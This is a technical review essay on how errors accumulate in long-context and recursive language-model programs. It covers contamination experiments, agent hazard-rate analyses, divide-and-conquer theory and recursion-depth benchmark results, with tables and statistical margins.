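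To separate the effect of a longer context from that of contamination by earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Scale largely removed the effect of length, at least over 100 turns, but not the effect of contamination. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors.

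Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is the same ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. A model given a history full of wrong answers may continue the pattern.

Reasoning privately before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were then as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and the program deleted it after each turn. Training may also matter, because reinforcement learning rewards these models more for right answers than for plausible continuations. Gemma3 models that used ordinary step-by-step reasoning were still affected by earlier errors.

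Asking models to recheck their work helped Gemma3 early on, but the checks filled the context sooner, and the thinking Qwen3 models sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. This was possible because the latest total contained everything the model needed from earlier turns.

It is less certain that the findings from this task apply to practical work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed agent runs from three benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled contamination. They acknowledge that deciding which steps are correct in such runs is subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake only because it never found a better approach.

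*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also finds that error rates rise with length. Its experiments gave models repetitive tasks, such as replacing letters in a string by a fixed rule. The share of fully correct outputs fell faster than exponentially and collapsed around a characteristic length. The paper models this share as exp(−β<sub>0</sub>Nα<sup>N−1</sup>), where *N* is the output length and α measures how errors accumulate. If α is 1, the decline is exponential. With illustrative values of 0.001 for β<sub>0</sub> and 1.02 for α, success is 88% at length 50, 49% at length 100 and 6% at length 150. Success just before the collapse can therefore mislead people into expecting success at slightly greater lengths.

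An error rate can also rise because the task gets harder. In Serval's ledger test, the model had to recognise records it had seen before, and its error rate on this part rose from 0.19% to 1.1% per step after step 200. But repeats 150 or 300 records apart could occur only late in the run. On repeats 5 or 40 records apart, the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. The increase came from the more distant repeats and from new records that the model wrongly reported as old. The later steps were harder, and the test could not separate the effects of time, context length and the number of records to remember.

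Theory gives some reason to expect error to grow with length. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) analyses models that learn by predicting the next token but are not expressive enough to represent the true distribution of text. It examines how many times larger the trained model's error can be than that of the best model of the same kind. For ordinary next-token prediction, this factor grows with sequence length. A more robust version of the training keeps the growth roughly proportional to length, and no training objective of this type can do better. Other methods could in principle keep the factor constant, but no efficient algorithm comes close, even for a simple class of linear models.

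This result supports LeCun's suspicion that the training method amplifies errors, but proportional growth is far milder than exponential collapse. The factor also multiplies the error of the best available model, so it does little harm if that error is tiny. The analysis concerns what a model learns in training, so it doesn't limit what a program can achieve by checking the model's output or giving it a fresh context.

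### Agents on longer tasks

Tests on practical tasks are closer to how people use agents, but they make it harder to tell why success falls. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, recording 23,392 attempts. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to complete them. In the standard setup, average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones.

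The average success rates do not support Khanal and colleagues' conclusion that success falls faster than the product formula predicts. Their calculation treats a medium task as two short tasks and a long task as four, so success should be the short-task rate squared for medium tasks and raised to the fourth power for long ones. Raising the mean short-task rate of 76.3% to these powers gives 58% and 34%. Because the models differ widely, it is fairer to raise each model's rate separately and then average the results, as in this table.

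| Task length | Time for a person | Observed success | Product formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | Starting point |
| Medium | 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 62% |
| Long | 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 46% |
| Very long | Over 120 minutes | 52.1% | Below 46% |

Success is slightly lower than predicted on medium tasks and higher than predicted on the two longer groups. The paper illustrates its claim with Qwen3 30B on long tasks and Mistral Nemo on medium ones, both of which did much worse than the formula predicted. But eight of the ten models did better than predicted on long tasks.

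The data don't establish a slower decline either, because each group contains different tasks and the time a person takes is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Average scores with partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 across the four groups in software, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

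Khanal and colleagues also found that the model GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. They interpret this as a sign that errors lead to more errors, but it could equally mean that the longer tasks were harder from the start.

The same difficulty affects the best-known data on agents and task length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested agents mainly on software tasks and estimated the task length at which each agent succeeds half the time. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) argued that the results could be explained by a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Each agent would then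 have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. A constant hazard implies that the task length for 80% success is about a third of the length for 50% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, so the 80% length was about a quarter of the 50% length. METR reports that it is generally between a quarter and a sixth, so success falls off earlier than a constant hazard predicts and then declines more slowly.

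In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted the data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)<sup>k</sup>), where *t* is task length and *s* sets the scale. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls over time if *k* is lower. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. This seemed to show that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets, and that the effect is stronger in people.

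Averaging over tasks of different difficulty can produce the same curve even if no agent improves. If half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance that an agent gets through each hour without failing, and half are hard, with a 30% chance, the agent succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks. A constant hazard would then imply success rates of 36% on two-hour tasks and 13% on four-hour tasks, but the actual averages are 45% and 33%, because most successes at those lengths are on easy tasks. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

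Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kind fitted to METR's data can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the hazard within a task is constant, two runs both succeed as often as one run succeeds on a task twice as long. The task on which one run succeeds that often is more than twice as long if the hazard falls, and less than twice as long if it rises.

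Zhao applies this test to METR's records of individual runs and finds no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older of two data releases, the evidence points to a rising hazard for the five most capable models. In the newer release, nine of the ten most capable models show a rising hazard when Zhao includes all tasks, but none does when the analysis includes only tasks for which METR measured human completion times.

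These results depend on several assumptions that the data can't test, including that tasks of different lengths have the same spread of difficulty. A rising hazard might mean that errors compound, or that the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need to do them. To tell these apart, researchers would need to run the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running total. The agent data therefore support neither a constant error rate nor a falling one. In the controlled tests, which used simpler tasks, error rates rose in models that answer without thinking.

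### From chains to trees

In a recursive program, each child starts with a clean context that doesn't contain its siblings' mistakes. The gains from showing models only their recent turns suggest that this should help, as long as the subquestion contains everything the child needs. Wrong information can still reach the child through the subquestion, and a wrong subanswer enters the parent's context. A root that works through many rounds of code and output also builds up a long history, so the results on chains apply to the root itself.

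In the earlier tree of depth 5, which has 364 calls, a path from a leaf to the root includes at most six calls, so a leaf's error can pass through only five parents. An error can still start in any of the 364 calls, and the short path leaves few chances to correct it. If each of the five parents had a 20% chance of correcting a leaf's error, the error would still reach the final answer 33% of the time. In a long chain, the model may have hundreds of later steps in which it could notice an early error, and it has access to the earlier work at those steps, whereas a parent call receives only the subanswer.

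A tree also needs parent calls to split the task and synthesize the results. The work of this tree's 243 leaves could instead be done as a chain of 243 steps in a single context, with no splitting and no synthesis beyond updating the result. If every step has a 1% error rate and nothing repairs errors, the chain succeeds 8.7% of the time. The tree has 121 parent calls in addition to its leaves, so it succeeds 2.6% of the time.

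The chain loses this advantage if its average error rate rises to 1.5%, assuming that the tree's parents err no more often than its leaves. So under the product formula, recursion is more reliable when working in one long context raises the error rate by more than 50%. Qwen3-32B far exceeded that threshold when it answered without thinking, going from nearly perfect to an average error rate of at least 4.5% within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues found no contamination in models that think before each answer, so for those models recursion has less benefit to offset the errors its extra parents add.

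## The case that recursion contains errors

Optimists accept the arithmetic of the product formula but question the numbers put into it. They argue that a fresh context keeps one call's mistakes from causing others, that smaller questions can be easier by enough to offset the added risk of error from extra calls, and that many wrong subanswers don't change the root answer.

### What isolation removes

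Yang, Srebro and Li point out that a mistake can also spread through an equally long computation in a single text, so long computations are risky with or without recursion. Unlike a single text, a recursive program discards a child's working, so slips in that working cannot mislead the parent or the child's siblings.

Suppose a child call multiplies two numbers and gets two wrong products before the right one. The parent receives only the right product. If the whole run were a single text instead, the wrong products would stay in view until the end, and the model might later copy one by mistake or make more errors through contamination.

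A recursive model often works with far less text at each step than a model that writes everything in one text. Yang, Srebro and Li trained small models of both kinds to analyse positions in the board game Go. The longest context at any step was 16,356 tokens for the single-text model and 54 for the recursive one.

Isolation should keep mistakes elsewhere in the tree from raising the error rate of later calls, but it does not protect a parent call from a wrong subanswer. The argument therefore supports a constant per-call error rate without showing that the rate is low enough for a large tree.

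### Why depth adds computing power

Yang, Srebro and Li also prove that recursion lets a model solve problems that it cannot solve in a single context of the same size. Their theorems limit each call's context to roughly S, which must be at least the length of the input. The problems a model can solve within this limit depend on how many levels of calls it may use.

| Levels of calls below the root | Problems a model can solve with contexts of size about S |
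|---|---|
| None | Those that take about S steps, and none that need much more than S² |
| A fixed number | Those that need about S units of memory, however long they take |
| No limit | Those that take up to 2<sup>S</sup> steps, or a fixed power of that |

In the proof for unlimited depth, each context holds the input and a short index, which gives a time step and a memory position in the computation the model is simulating. Numbering a million steps takes only about 20 binary digits, so the contexts can stay short even when the computation is very long.

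The middle row is also the limit for any program that works in a single context, however it manages the text. A program that regularly replaces its working with a summary reaches that limit, so recursion adds power over summarising only if its depth can grow with the problem rather than being fixed. More elaborate programs around the calls don't go beyond the last row.

The theorems assume that every call does its step correctly, and the depth they require can grow exponentially. Under the independence model, a stack of a million nested calls, each with one child, succeeds 90% of the time only if the language model errs about once in ten million calls. For a model that makes mistakes, the theorems mainly show that the alternative to a deep tree may be an exponentially longer text rather than a short, reliable one.

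### When smaller questions pay for the split

Whether splitting a task raises the chance of success depends on how quickly accuracy falls with size. A simple model can show this. Suppose that a single call answers a task of size *s* correctly with probability

A(s) = exp(−L s<sup>α</sup>)

Here *L* sets the overall difficulty, and α determines how fast difficulty grows with size. If the error rate per unit of work is constant, α is 1. If it rises in proportion to the work already done, α is 2, and if it falls as the work goes on, α is below 1.

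Now a parent splits the task into *b* equal parts and needs all of them. Each part has size s/b, so its child succeeds with probability exp(−L (s/b)<sup>α</sup>). If the children err independently, the probability that all *b* succeed is exp(−L s<sup>α</sup> b<sup>1−α</sup>). The split and the synthesis must also succeed, which multiplies this by vc. The result exceeds the direct accuracy when

L s<sup>α</sup> (1 − b<sup>1−α</sup>) > ln(1/(vc))

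The left side is the gain from asking smaller questions, and the right side is the loss from the parent's own errors. The gain is zero when α is 1, because the parts together are as risky as the whole, and negative when α is below 1. Splitting can therefore help only if α is above 1.

Suppose a single call gets a task right 40% of the time, and a parent splits the task into four parts with vc at 90%. If α is 2, each child succeeds 94% of the time, all four succeed 80% of the time, and the split raises overall success to about 72%. If α is 1, each child succeeds only 80% of the time, all four succeed 40% of the time, and overall success falls to 36%. An α of 1.2 gives 45%. With α at 2, this split helps whenever a single call would succeed less than 87% of the time, but with α at 1.2, it helps only below 65%.

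The same model can show how many times to split. The table continues the example with α = 2, and each further level splits every part into four again.

| Depth | Success with vc at 90% | Success with vc at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 72% | 79% |
| 2 | 56% | 90% |
| 3 | 11% | 80% |

After one or two levels, the questions are so easy that splitting them further helps very little, while each new level multiplies the number of parent calls that can make mistakes. The best depth depends mostly on how reliable those parent calls are.

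Recursion also does not stop success from falling as tasks get larger, though it slows the decline from faster than exponential to exponential. If the example task becomes four times as large, a single call succeeds less than once in a million attempts. A tree of depth 2 with leaves of the same size as in the 72% case succeeds about 24% of the time, which is 0.72 to the fourth power, times 0.9 for the new root.

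*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves a general form of this result for long texts. It defines loss as the negative logarithm of the share of the ideal score that a system achieves. If a single call's loss grows faster than linearly with text length, and the loss for each piece stays bounded, then beyond some length splitting the text gives a lower loss than a single call, even if the single call uses a stronger model.

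Xu and colleagues tested splitting 128,000-token texts into pieces, using 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Splitting helped with answering questions, summarising, and finding a number of a given rank in a long list. It did not help with naming a masked speaker in a long dialogue, where the clues were scattered across the text. Smaller pieces did not always give better results, and on one set of questions Llama scored 0.63 with pieces of 16,000 tokens but 0.55 with pieces of 2,000. Newer models can handle longer texts, so the lengths at which splitting starts to help have probably changed.

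Their list task also shows how a parent can lower vc. When the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, each child must return the two smallest numbers in its piece. If each returns only its second smallest, the parent may never receive the answer. Xu and colleagues got clearly better results by having a model plan the instructions to children and parent together than by telling each child to solve the problem for its own piece.

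Developers can also raise vc by having fixed code do the split instead of the model. Roy and colleagues compared their version of the RLM, in which fixed code controls the recursion, with the ordinary RLM on four tasks and nine models. Their version did better in 29 of the 36 comparisons. Part of the gain may come from avoiding crashes and endless loops. The method also requires developers to know the task's structure in advance.

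### How fast difficulty grows

The case for smaller questions therefore depends on α, which corresponds to the shape parameter *k* of the Weibull curves researchers have fitted to agents' success rates. Ord's constant hazard rate means α is 1. The later estimate of about 0.6 would mean that splitting a task makes failure more likely even with a perfect parent. But those curves average over many tasks, whereas the effect of splitting depends on how the risk grows within one task.

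Zhao's estimates from repeated runs are more favourable. For the most capable models, the median corresponds to an α of about 1.9 in the newer data release and 2.6 in the older one. Across all models in the newer release, it is about 1.5, falling to 1.3 for tasks on which METR timed people and 1.0 for tasks whose duration METR estimated. These figures apply to splitting only if a quarter of a long task is about as hard as a whole task a quarter as long, which cannot be established from these data.

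The controlled experiments on single texts give more direct support. When models answered without thinking, their error rates rose with length, which is what an α above 1 means. When private reasoning keeps the error rate level, α is close to 1 and splitting the text helps little, unless the text is too long for one call.

A different theory reaches a similar conclusion by measuring size as the number of possible answers. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) treats answering a question as choosing among *m* options and derives an error that grows as m<sup>2/d</sup>, where *d* is the number of independent ways the inputs vary. A model can pick one of *N* answers directly or narrow them down through a sequence of smaller choices. The errors of the smaller choices add up, while their numbers of options multiply to *N*.

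Suppose *d* is 4, so that the error grows as the square root of the number of options. A direct choice among 10,000 answers then has an error of 100, in arbitrary units. Splitting it into two choices of 100 options each reduces the total error to 20, and four choices of 10 options each reduce it to about 13. Splitting it into 13 or 14 yes-or-no choices raises the total to about 19. The best number of options per choice is e<sup>d/2</sup>, or about 7 in this example. For a question with only four possible answers, splitting the choice in two raises the error from 2 to 2.8.

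Nadgir and colleagues developed this theory for reasoning in a single text, and it has no separate term for a bad split or a faulty synthesis. The error formula also comes from an upper bound, and the calculation assumes that the number of options in each smaller choice determines how easy that choice is to learn from the training data. The calculation supports the idea that a best depth exists more than it supports any particular value.

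### Wrong subanswers that do no damage

The calculations so far assume that one wrong subanswer always makes the parent's answer wrong. The pass-through rate *w*, the probability that this happens, relaxes the assumption.

A second simple model follows errors up the tree. Let ε be the per-call error rate and q<sub>k</sub> the probability that a tree of depth *k* returns a wrong answer. A parent can be wrong because it errs itself, or because one of its *b* children returns a wrong subanswer that passes through. Adding up these probabilities gives an approximate upper limit:

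q<sub>k</sub> ≤ ε + b w q<sub>k−1</sub>

A leaf is wrong with probability ε, so at depth *d* the limit is

q<sub>d</sub> ≤ ε (1 + bw + (bw)² + … + (bw)<sup>d</sup>)

Each term covers one level of the tree. The level *k* steps below the root has b<sup>k</sup> calls, and an error in any of them must pass through *k* parents to reach the root, which happens with probability w<sup>k</sup>. If bw is below 1, the terms shrink with depth, and the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − bw). If bw is above 1, the terms grow with depth.

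With three children per parent and a pass-through rate of 25%, bw is 0.75 and the limit is 4ε. With a 1% error rate, the root is therefore wrong at most about 4% of the time, however deep the tree is. The table gives the limit for other pass-through rates, with the same number of children and the same error rate.

| Pass-through rate | bw | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 3.8% |
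| 33% | 1 | 4% | 6% | 11% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 8% | 21% | No useful limit |
| 100% | 3 | 40% | No useful limit | No useful limit |

The last row is the union bound. With the same error rate, a tree of depth 5 fails 97% of the time under the independence model, but only about 3% of the time at a pass-through rate of 25%. The assumption about pass-through makes a larger difference than any other in the pessimistic argument.

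When the pass-through rate is 50%, the limit soon exceeds 100%. If calls err independently, though, the tree's actual failure rate is 18% at depth 5 and 60% at depth 10, and then levels off at about 77%.

The pass-through rate depends partly on the task. In the quiz task, *w* is close to 1 if the root must give an exact total, and much lower if it only has to decide whether the total exceeds 200. In the search for one clause among a thousand contracts, only one child at each level has the relevant contract. If the other children's errors do no harm, *w* averages 1/b and bw is 1. The risk then grows only in proportion to the number of calls on the path from that contract to the root.

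Logical expressions are another case where errors often disappear. An AND of two inputs is true only if both are true, so a wrong value for one input doesn't change the result when the other is false. If the other input is equally likely to be true or false, *w* is 50%, and with two inputs *bw* is again 1. When a call adds two numbers instead, a wrong value for either one makes the sum wrong, so *bw* is 2.

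The limit is only approximate because it accounts for wrong subanswers one at a time. Suppose a parent takes the majority answer of three children. One wrong child never changes the result, so *w* is zero, but two children that make the same mistake outvote the third. Copies of one model may well make the same mistake, and a pass-through rate measured with single errors would then be too low.

### Models trained to recurse

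Yang, Srebro and Li tested recursion on SAT, the problem of deciding whether true and false values can be assigned to variables to satisfy every condition in a list. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to search by trial and error. Each call receives the original problem and the values chosen so far. It returns yes or no if it can decide, and otherwise makes a child call with one more variable assigned a value. If the child returns no, the parent tries the opposite value.

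The trained model was right on 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones. Guessing would score 50%. The hard puzzles had 31 to 50 conditions, and the training data contained none with more than 30. Much larger models that answered the same kinds of puzzle without special training did worse, with Qwen3-235B scoring 88%, 65% and 51%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recursion, because only the small model had trained on solutions. The result on hard puzzles is also uncertain. With 100 puzzles, the true rate could plausibly be between 54% and 73%.

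In this search, a parent can correct a child's false no but not its false yes. When a child wrongly returns no, the parent still tries the opposite value and may find a solution there. When a child wrongly returns yes, every parent above it also returns yes, so a single false yes is enough to make the final answer wrong on a puzzle with no solution.

The Go experiment is a fairer test. The task was to decide whether the player to move on a 4×4 board can force a win. An exact solver produced the training traces, which record every position it examined and the result it returned. Yang, Srebro and Li trained three models on these traces, each with 3.18 million parameters. One wrote the whole search in a single text, one also used a single text but could erase finished work and keep its conclusions, and one used recursive calls.

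The recursive model reproduced the solver's complete trace on 91.8% of new positions like those in training, compared with 73.4% for the plain chain and 71.0% for the chain with erasing. The gap was larger when the models trained on short traces and then had to produce longer ones. The recursive model reproduced 38.5% of these, compared with 1.0% for the plain chain and 5.6% for the chain with erasing. The recursive model still failed on most of the longer searches, but this measure counts any departure from the solver's trace as a failure, even one that doesn't change the final answer.

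On the ordinary test positions, the plain chain gave the right outcome 96.9% of the time but a valid proof of it only 81.6% of the time. More than four-fifths of its runs without a valid proof therefore still ended in the right answer. The recursive model gave the right outcome 99.2% of the time and a valid proof 96.9% of the time. These results are weak evidence that many search errors do not affect the final answer, but they overstate the effect, because the only possible answers are a win or a loss and a guess is often right.

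### Longer and deeper than the training data

A call can depend on irrelevant text even when that text contains no mistakes. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues examined this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* by training small models to evaluate nested expressions, such as the earlier example of doubling, squaring and adding. They trained a chain model and a recursive model on the same runs to predict the same next tokens. The only difference was the input, which was the whole trace so far for the chain model and just the current call for the recursive model.

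Both models were almost perfect on expressions like those in training once they had enough data. In a harder test, the models trained only on traces of up to 595 tokens and then had to evaluate expressions with longer traces.

| Trace length relative to the training limit | Recursive model | Chain model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
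| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Part of the recursive model's decline came from individual calls that were longer than any in training. Without those cases, its accuracy on the longest traces was 85.0%. In a similar test, the models were trained on recursion up to 10 levels deep, counting the root, and then tested on problems that required more than twice that depth. The recursive model stayed highly accurate, while the chain model got steadily worse.

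Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to shortcuts that a full trace makes available. In one test, the root expression takes a value *z* from deep in the recursion, squares it twice and adds a number *y*, keeping only the last digit. During training, *y* always made the answer equal to *z*. For example, if *z* is 3, squaring it twice gives 1, and adding a *y* of 2 gives 3. A chain model can learn to copy *z* from the trace without doing the calculation. The root of the recursive model can't copy *z* because it receives only the 1 that results from the squaring.

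When *y* could take other values, the chain model's accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0%, and it answered *z* 92.7% of the time. The recursive model still scored 87.3%. Across six tests with different shortcuts, the chain model scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, and the recursive model scored between 86.0% and 99.7%.

If a call sees only its own subquestion, a model that answers that subquestion correctly in one tree will also answer it correctly in any other, at any depth, apart from randomness in sampling. A larger tree therefore doesn't by itself raise the model's error rate on that subquestion. But the model may get new subquestions wrong, and the total number of errors can still grow with the number of calls. The recursive model did well on long traces because its error rate was very low.

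Single models without recursion also have trouble with deep nesting. In *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, Zhiyuan He (2025) trained a small GPT-2-style model to evaluate true-or-false expressions in one pass, without writing out intermediate steps. The training expressions had at most five operations. On longer expressions, accuracy correlated much more strongly with nesting depth (−0.92 on average) than with the number of operations (−0.21).

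These correlations probably understate the effect of length. Among expressions of depth 4, accuracy fell from 100% with five operations to 70% with seven, then fluctuated without a clear trend. Zhiyuan He suggests that each layer can resolve only one level of nesting. But models with four and eight layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point at every depth, so the number of layers can't be the whole explanation.

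Zhiyuan He built a loop in which one model finds the innermost operations and another replaces them with their results, until only the answer remains. On true-or-false expressions of depth 12, the loop was right 66.7% of the time, while the single model was close to guessing at 51.8%. Repetition alone was not enough, because accuracy collapsed by depth 8 in a loop without the separate step for finding operations.

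The loop's accuracy also fell more slowly than it would in a strongly exponential decline. Zhiyuan He takes this as a sign that errors in different steps are correlated. The same pattern could appear if few errors pass from one step to the next, since AND and OR often give the right result even when an input is wrong.

### What exact training traces explain

The recursive models in the SAT, Go and expression experiments all learned from traces in which every split and every returned value was correct. This training can't explain why they did better than the chain models, even if it made recursion easy, because the chain models had the same help and still failed on longer problems. In the Go experiment, all three models learned from the same solver traces, and in the expression experiment, both models had the same tokens to predict.

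The objection applies more strongly to the high accuracy itself. Exact traces show the model how to divide each problem, so *v* is close to 1 on problems of the same kind. The subquestions are also unusually clear. The square of 3 is the same wherever it appears, but identifying the speaker of a line of dialogue may require a scene given to another child call. Synthesis is just as simple, often only choosing between yes and no or combining two digits. The experiments therefore test whether recursion contains errors when the model has already been shown a good way to split the task. A model that has only a prompt must find its own splits, and the effect of greater depth then varies between models.

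## Does accuracy fall as recursion gets deeper?

The May 2026 version of the RLM paper has the fullest test of depth in models guided only by a prompt. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder, a large open model for programming, with maximum depths of 0 to 3, where depth is the number of levels of calls below the root.

### The RLM depth sweep

Both models attempted four tasks.

| Task | What the model must do | Items | Input length in tokens |
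|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | Answer multiple-choice questions about a code repository | 50 | 23,000 to 4.2 million |
| BrowseComp+ | Answer questions by combining evidence from several of 1,000 documents | 150 | 6 to 11 million |
| OOLONG | Label the quiz questions in a list, then count or compare the labels | 50 | 131,000 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | List every pair of users whose questions meet certain conditions | 20 | 32,000 |

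CodeQA probably has 50 items, because every score on that task is a multiple of two points. A model scores high on OOLONG-Pairs only if its list contains most of the correct pairs and few wrong ones. The last column below is the unweighted average of the four scores.

| Model and maximum depth | CodeQA | BrowseComp+ | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 56.5 |
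| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 | 41.5 |

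GPT-5's average rose by about ten points when it could make sub-calls, and by another four when those sub-calls could make their own. The second gain came entirely from OOLONG-Pairs, since the other three scores fell or barely changed between depths 1 and 3. Doubling the list in OOLONG-Pairs quadruples the number of possible pairs, so this task may benefit most from splitting the work further.

Qwen3-Coder's average score fell by less than two points from depth 0 to depth 3, but its scores on individual benchmarks changed much more, in both directions. From depth 1 to depth 2, its OOLONG score fell by 22 points, equivalent to 11 fewer correct answers, while it answered 35 more questions correctly on BrowseComp+.

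### Syntax errors in sub-calls

Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's losses to faulty code. At depth 2 or more, a child may also have to write working code before it can answer, so a model that often makes syntax errors can fail in its children as well as at the root. In the product formula, extra depth would then raise the per-call error rate as well as the number of calls.

The supporting evidence comes from depth 1, where Qwen3-Coder made syntax errors far more often than GPT-5, even in runs that ended with the right answer. An RLM can correct its code in the next round, so a syntax error doesn't necessarily ruin the result. The evidence shows that Qwen3-Coder's code is unreliable, but not how many child calls failed for this reason at depths 2 and 3.

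Faulty code also can't explain the gain on BrowseComp+, where the same model wrote code in the same environment. Perhaps a child with its own code environment can search its share of the documents, and this helped more than the extra syntax errors hurt.

Mistakes in ending a run could spread in the same way. An RLM uses one marker to write out its final answer and another to return a variable. When Zhang and colleagues collected Qwen3-Coder runs to train a smaller model, they found the first marker misused in 16% of turns and the second in 13%. Models sometimes returned a plan as the final answer. At depth 1 only the root can make these mistakes, but at greater depths a child can also finish its work correctly and then return the wrong thing.

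### Wang's reproduction

Wang tested two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, without the RLM program and with it at maximum recursion depths of 1 and 2. One task, S-NIAH, was to find a particular number in a long, irrelevant text. The other, OOLONG, had lists of up to 65,536 tokens, half the length Zhang and colleagues used. Each score comes from a single run on 20 items.

| Model and task | No RLM | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
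|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Wang concludes that one level of recursion helps with complex tasks, while a second makes models "overthink". The first claim rests on DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 42.1 on OOLONG. But according to Wang's debugging notes, DeepSeek had found the answers without the RLM. It scored zero because it wrote long explanations where the test required a short line such as "Answer: 5". The rise therefore shows that the RLM made DeepSeek's answers easier to score, but it is little evidence of better reasoning. Kimi K2, which did follow the format, lost more than 26 points when it used the RLM.

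A similar problem nearly distorted Kimi's scores. At first all of its RLM runs failed because it wrapped its reasoning in tags that the program couldn't parse. After Wang added a step to remove the tags, the program could find the answers.

Wang describes three types of failure in the logs. In one S-NIAH run at depth 2, DeepSeek was asked to find the "special magic numbers" in the text but instead listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Wang attributes this to deep recursion making the model less grounded in the text. A simpler explanation would be that a child call received the question without the text and answered from memory.

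The second type is a formatting error. Kimi K2 computed a count of 5 on OOLONG and then returned the line of Python that would print it. This happened at depth 1 as well as depth 2. The third type is needless checking. DeepSeek spent more than 12 minutes on one OOLONG question at depth 2, writing out every label and tally when it only had to say which of two labels was more common.

Misplaced code and overlong answers are real failures for the program's users, but a better parser or stricter instructions might remove many of them. When a score counts these failures, its decline doesn't measure how fast reasoning errors build up.

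### How much the samples can show

With so few items, chance alone can move a score a long way. If a model scores a proportion *p* on *n* items, the standard error of that score is at most

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At a score of 50%, the standard error is 11 points for 20 items, 7 points for 50 and 4 points for 150. The difference between two scores is less certain than either score, so two scores near 50% on 50 items each must differ by about 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The table compares the main changes in accuracy with depth against this margin.

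| Change in maximum depth | Change in score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs, 1 to 3 | +18.0 | ±29 |
| GPT-5, average of four tasks, 1 to 3 | +4.2 | ±10 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp+, 1 to 2 | +23.3 | ±11 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG, 1 to 2 | −22.0 | ±18 |
| Qwen3-Coder, average of four tasks, 0 to 3 | −1.8 | ±9 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, S-NIAH, 1 to 2 | −15.0 | ±25 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG, 1 to 2 | −8.4 | ±30 |
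| Kimi K2, OOLONG, 1 to 2 | −5.0 | ±31 |

These margins are probably too wide, because they treat the two scores as independent samples even though every depth used the same items, and because partial credit makes scores vary less than right-or-wrong marks do. Calculating how much narrower they should be would require the results for each item.

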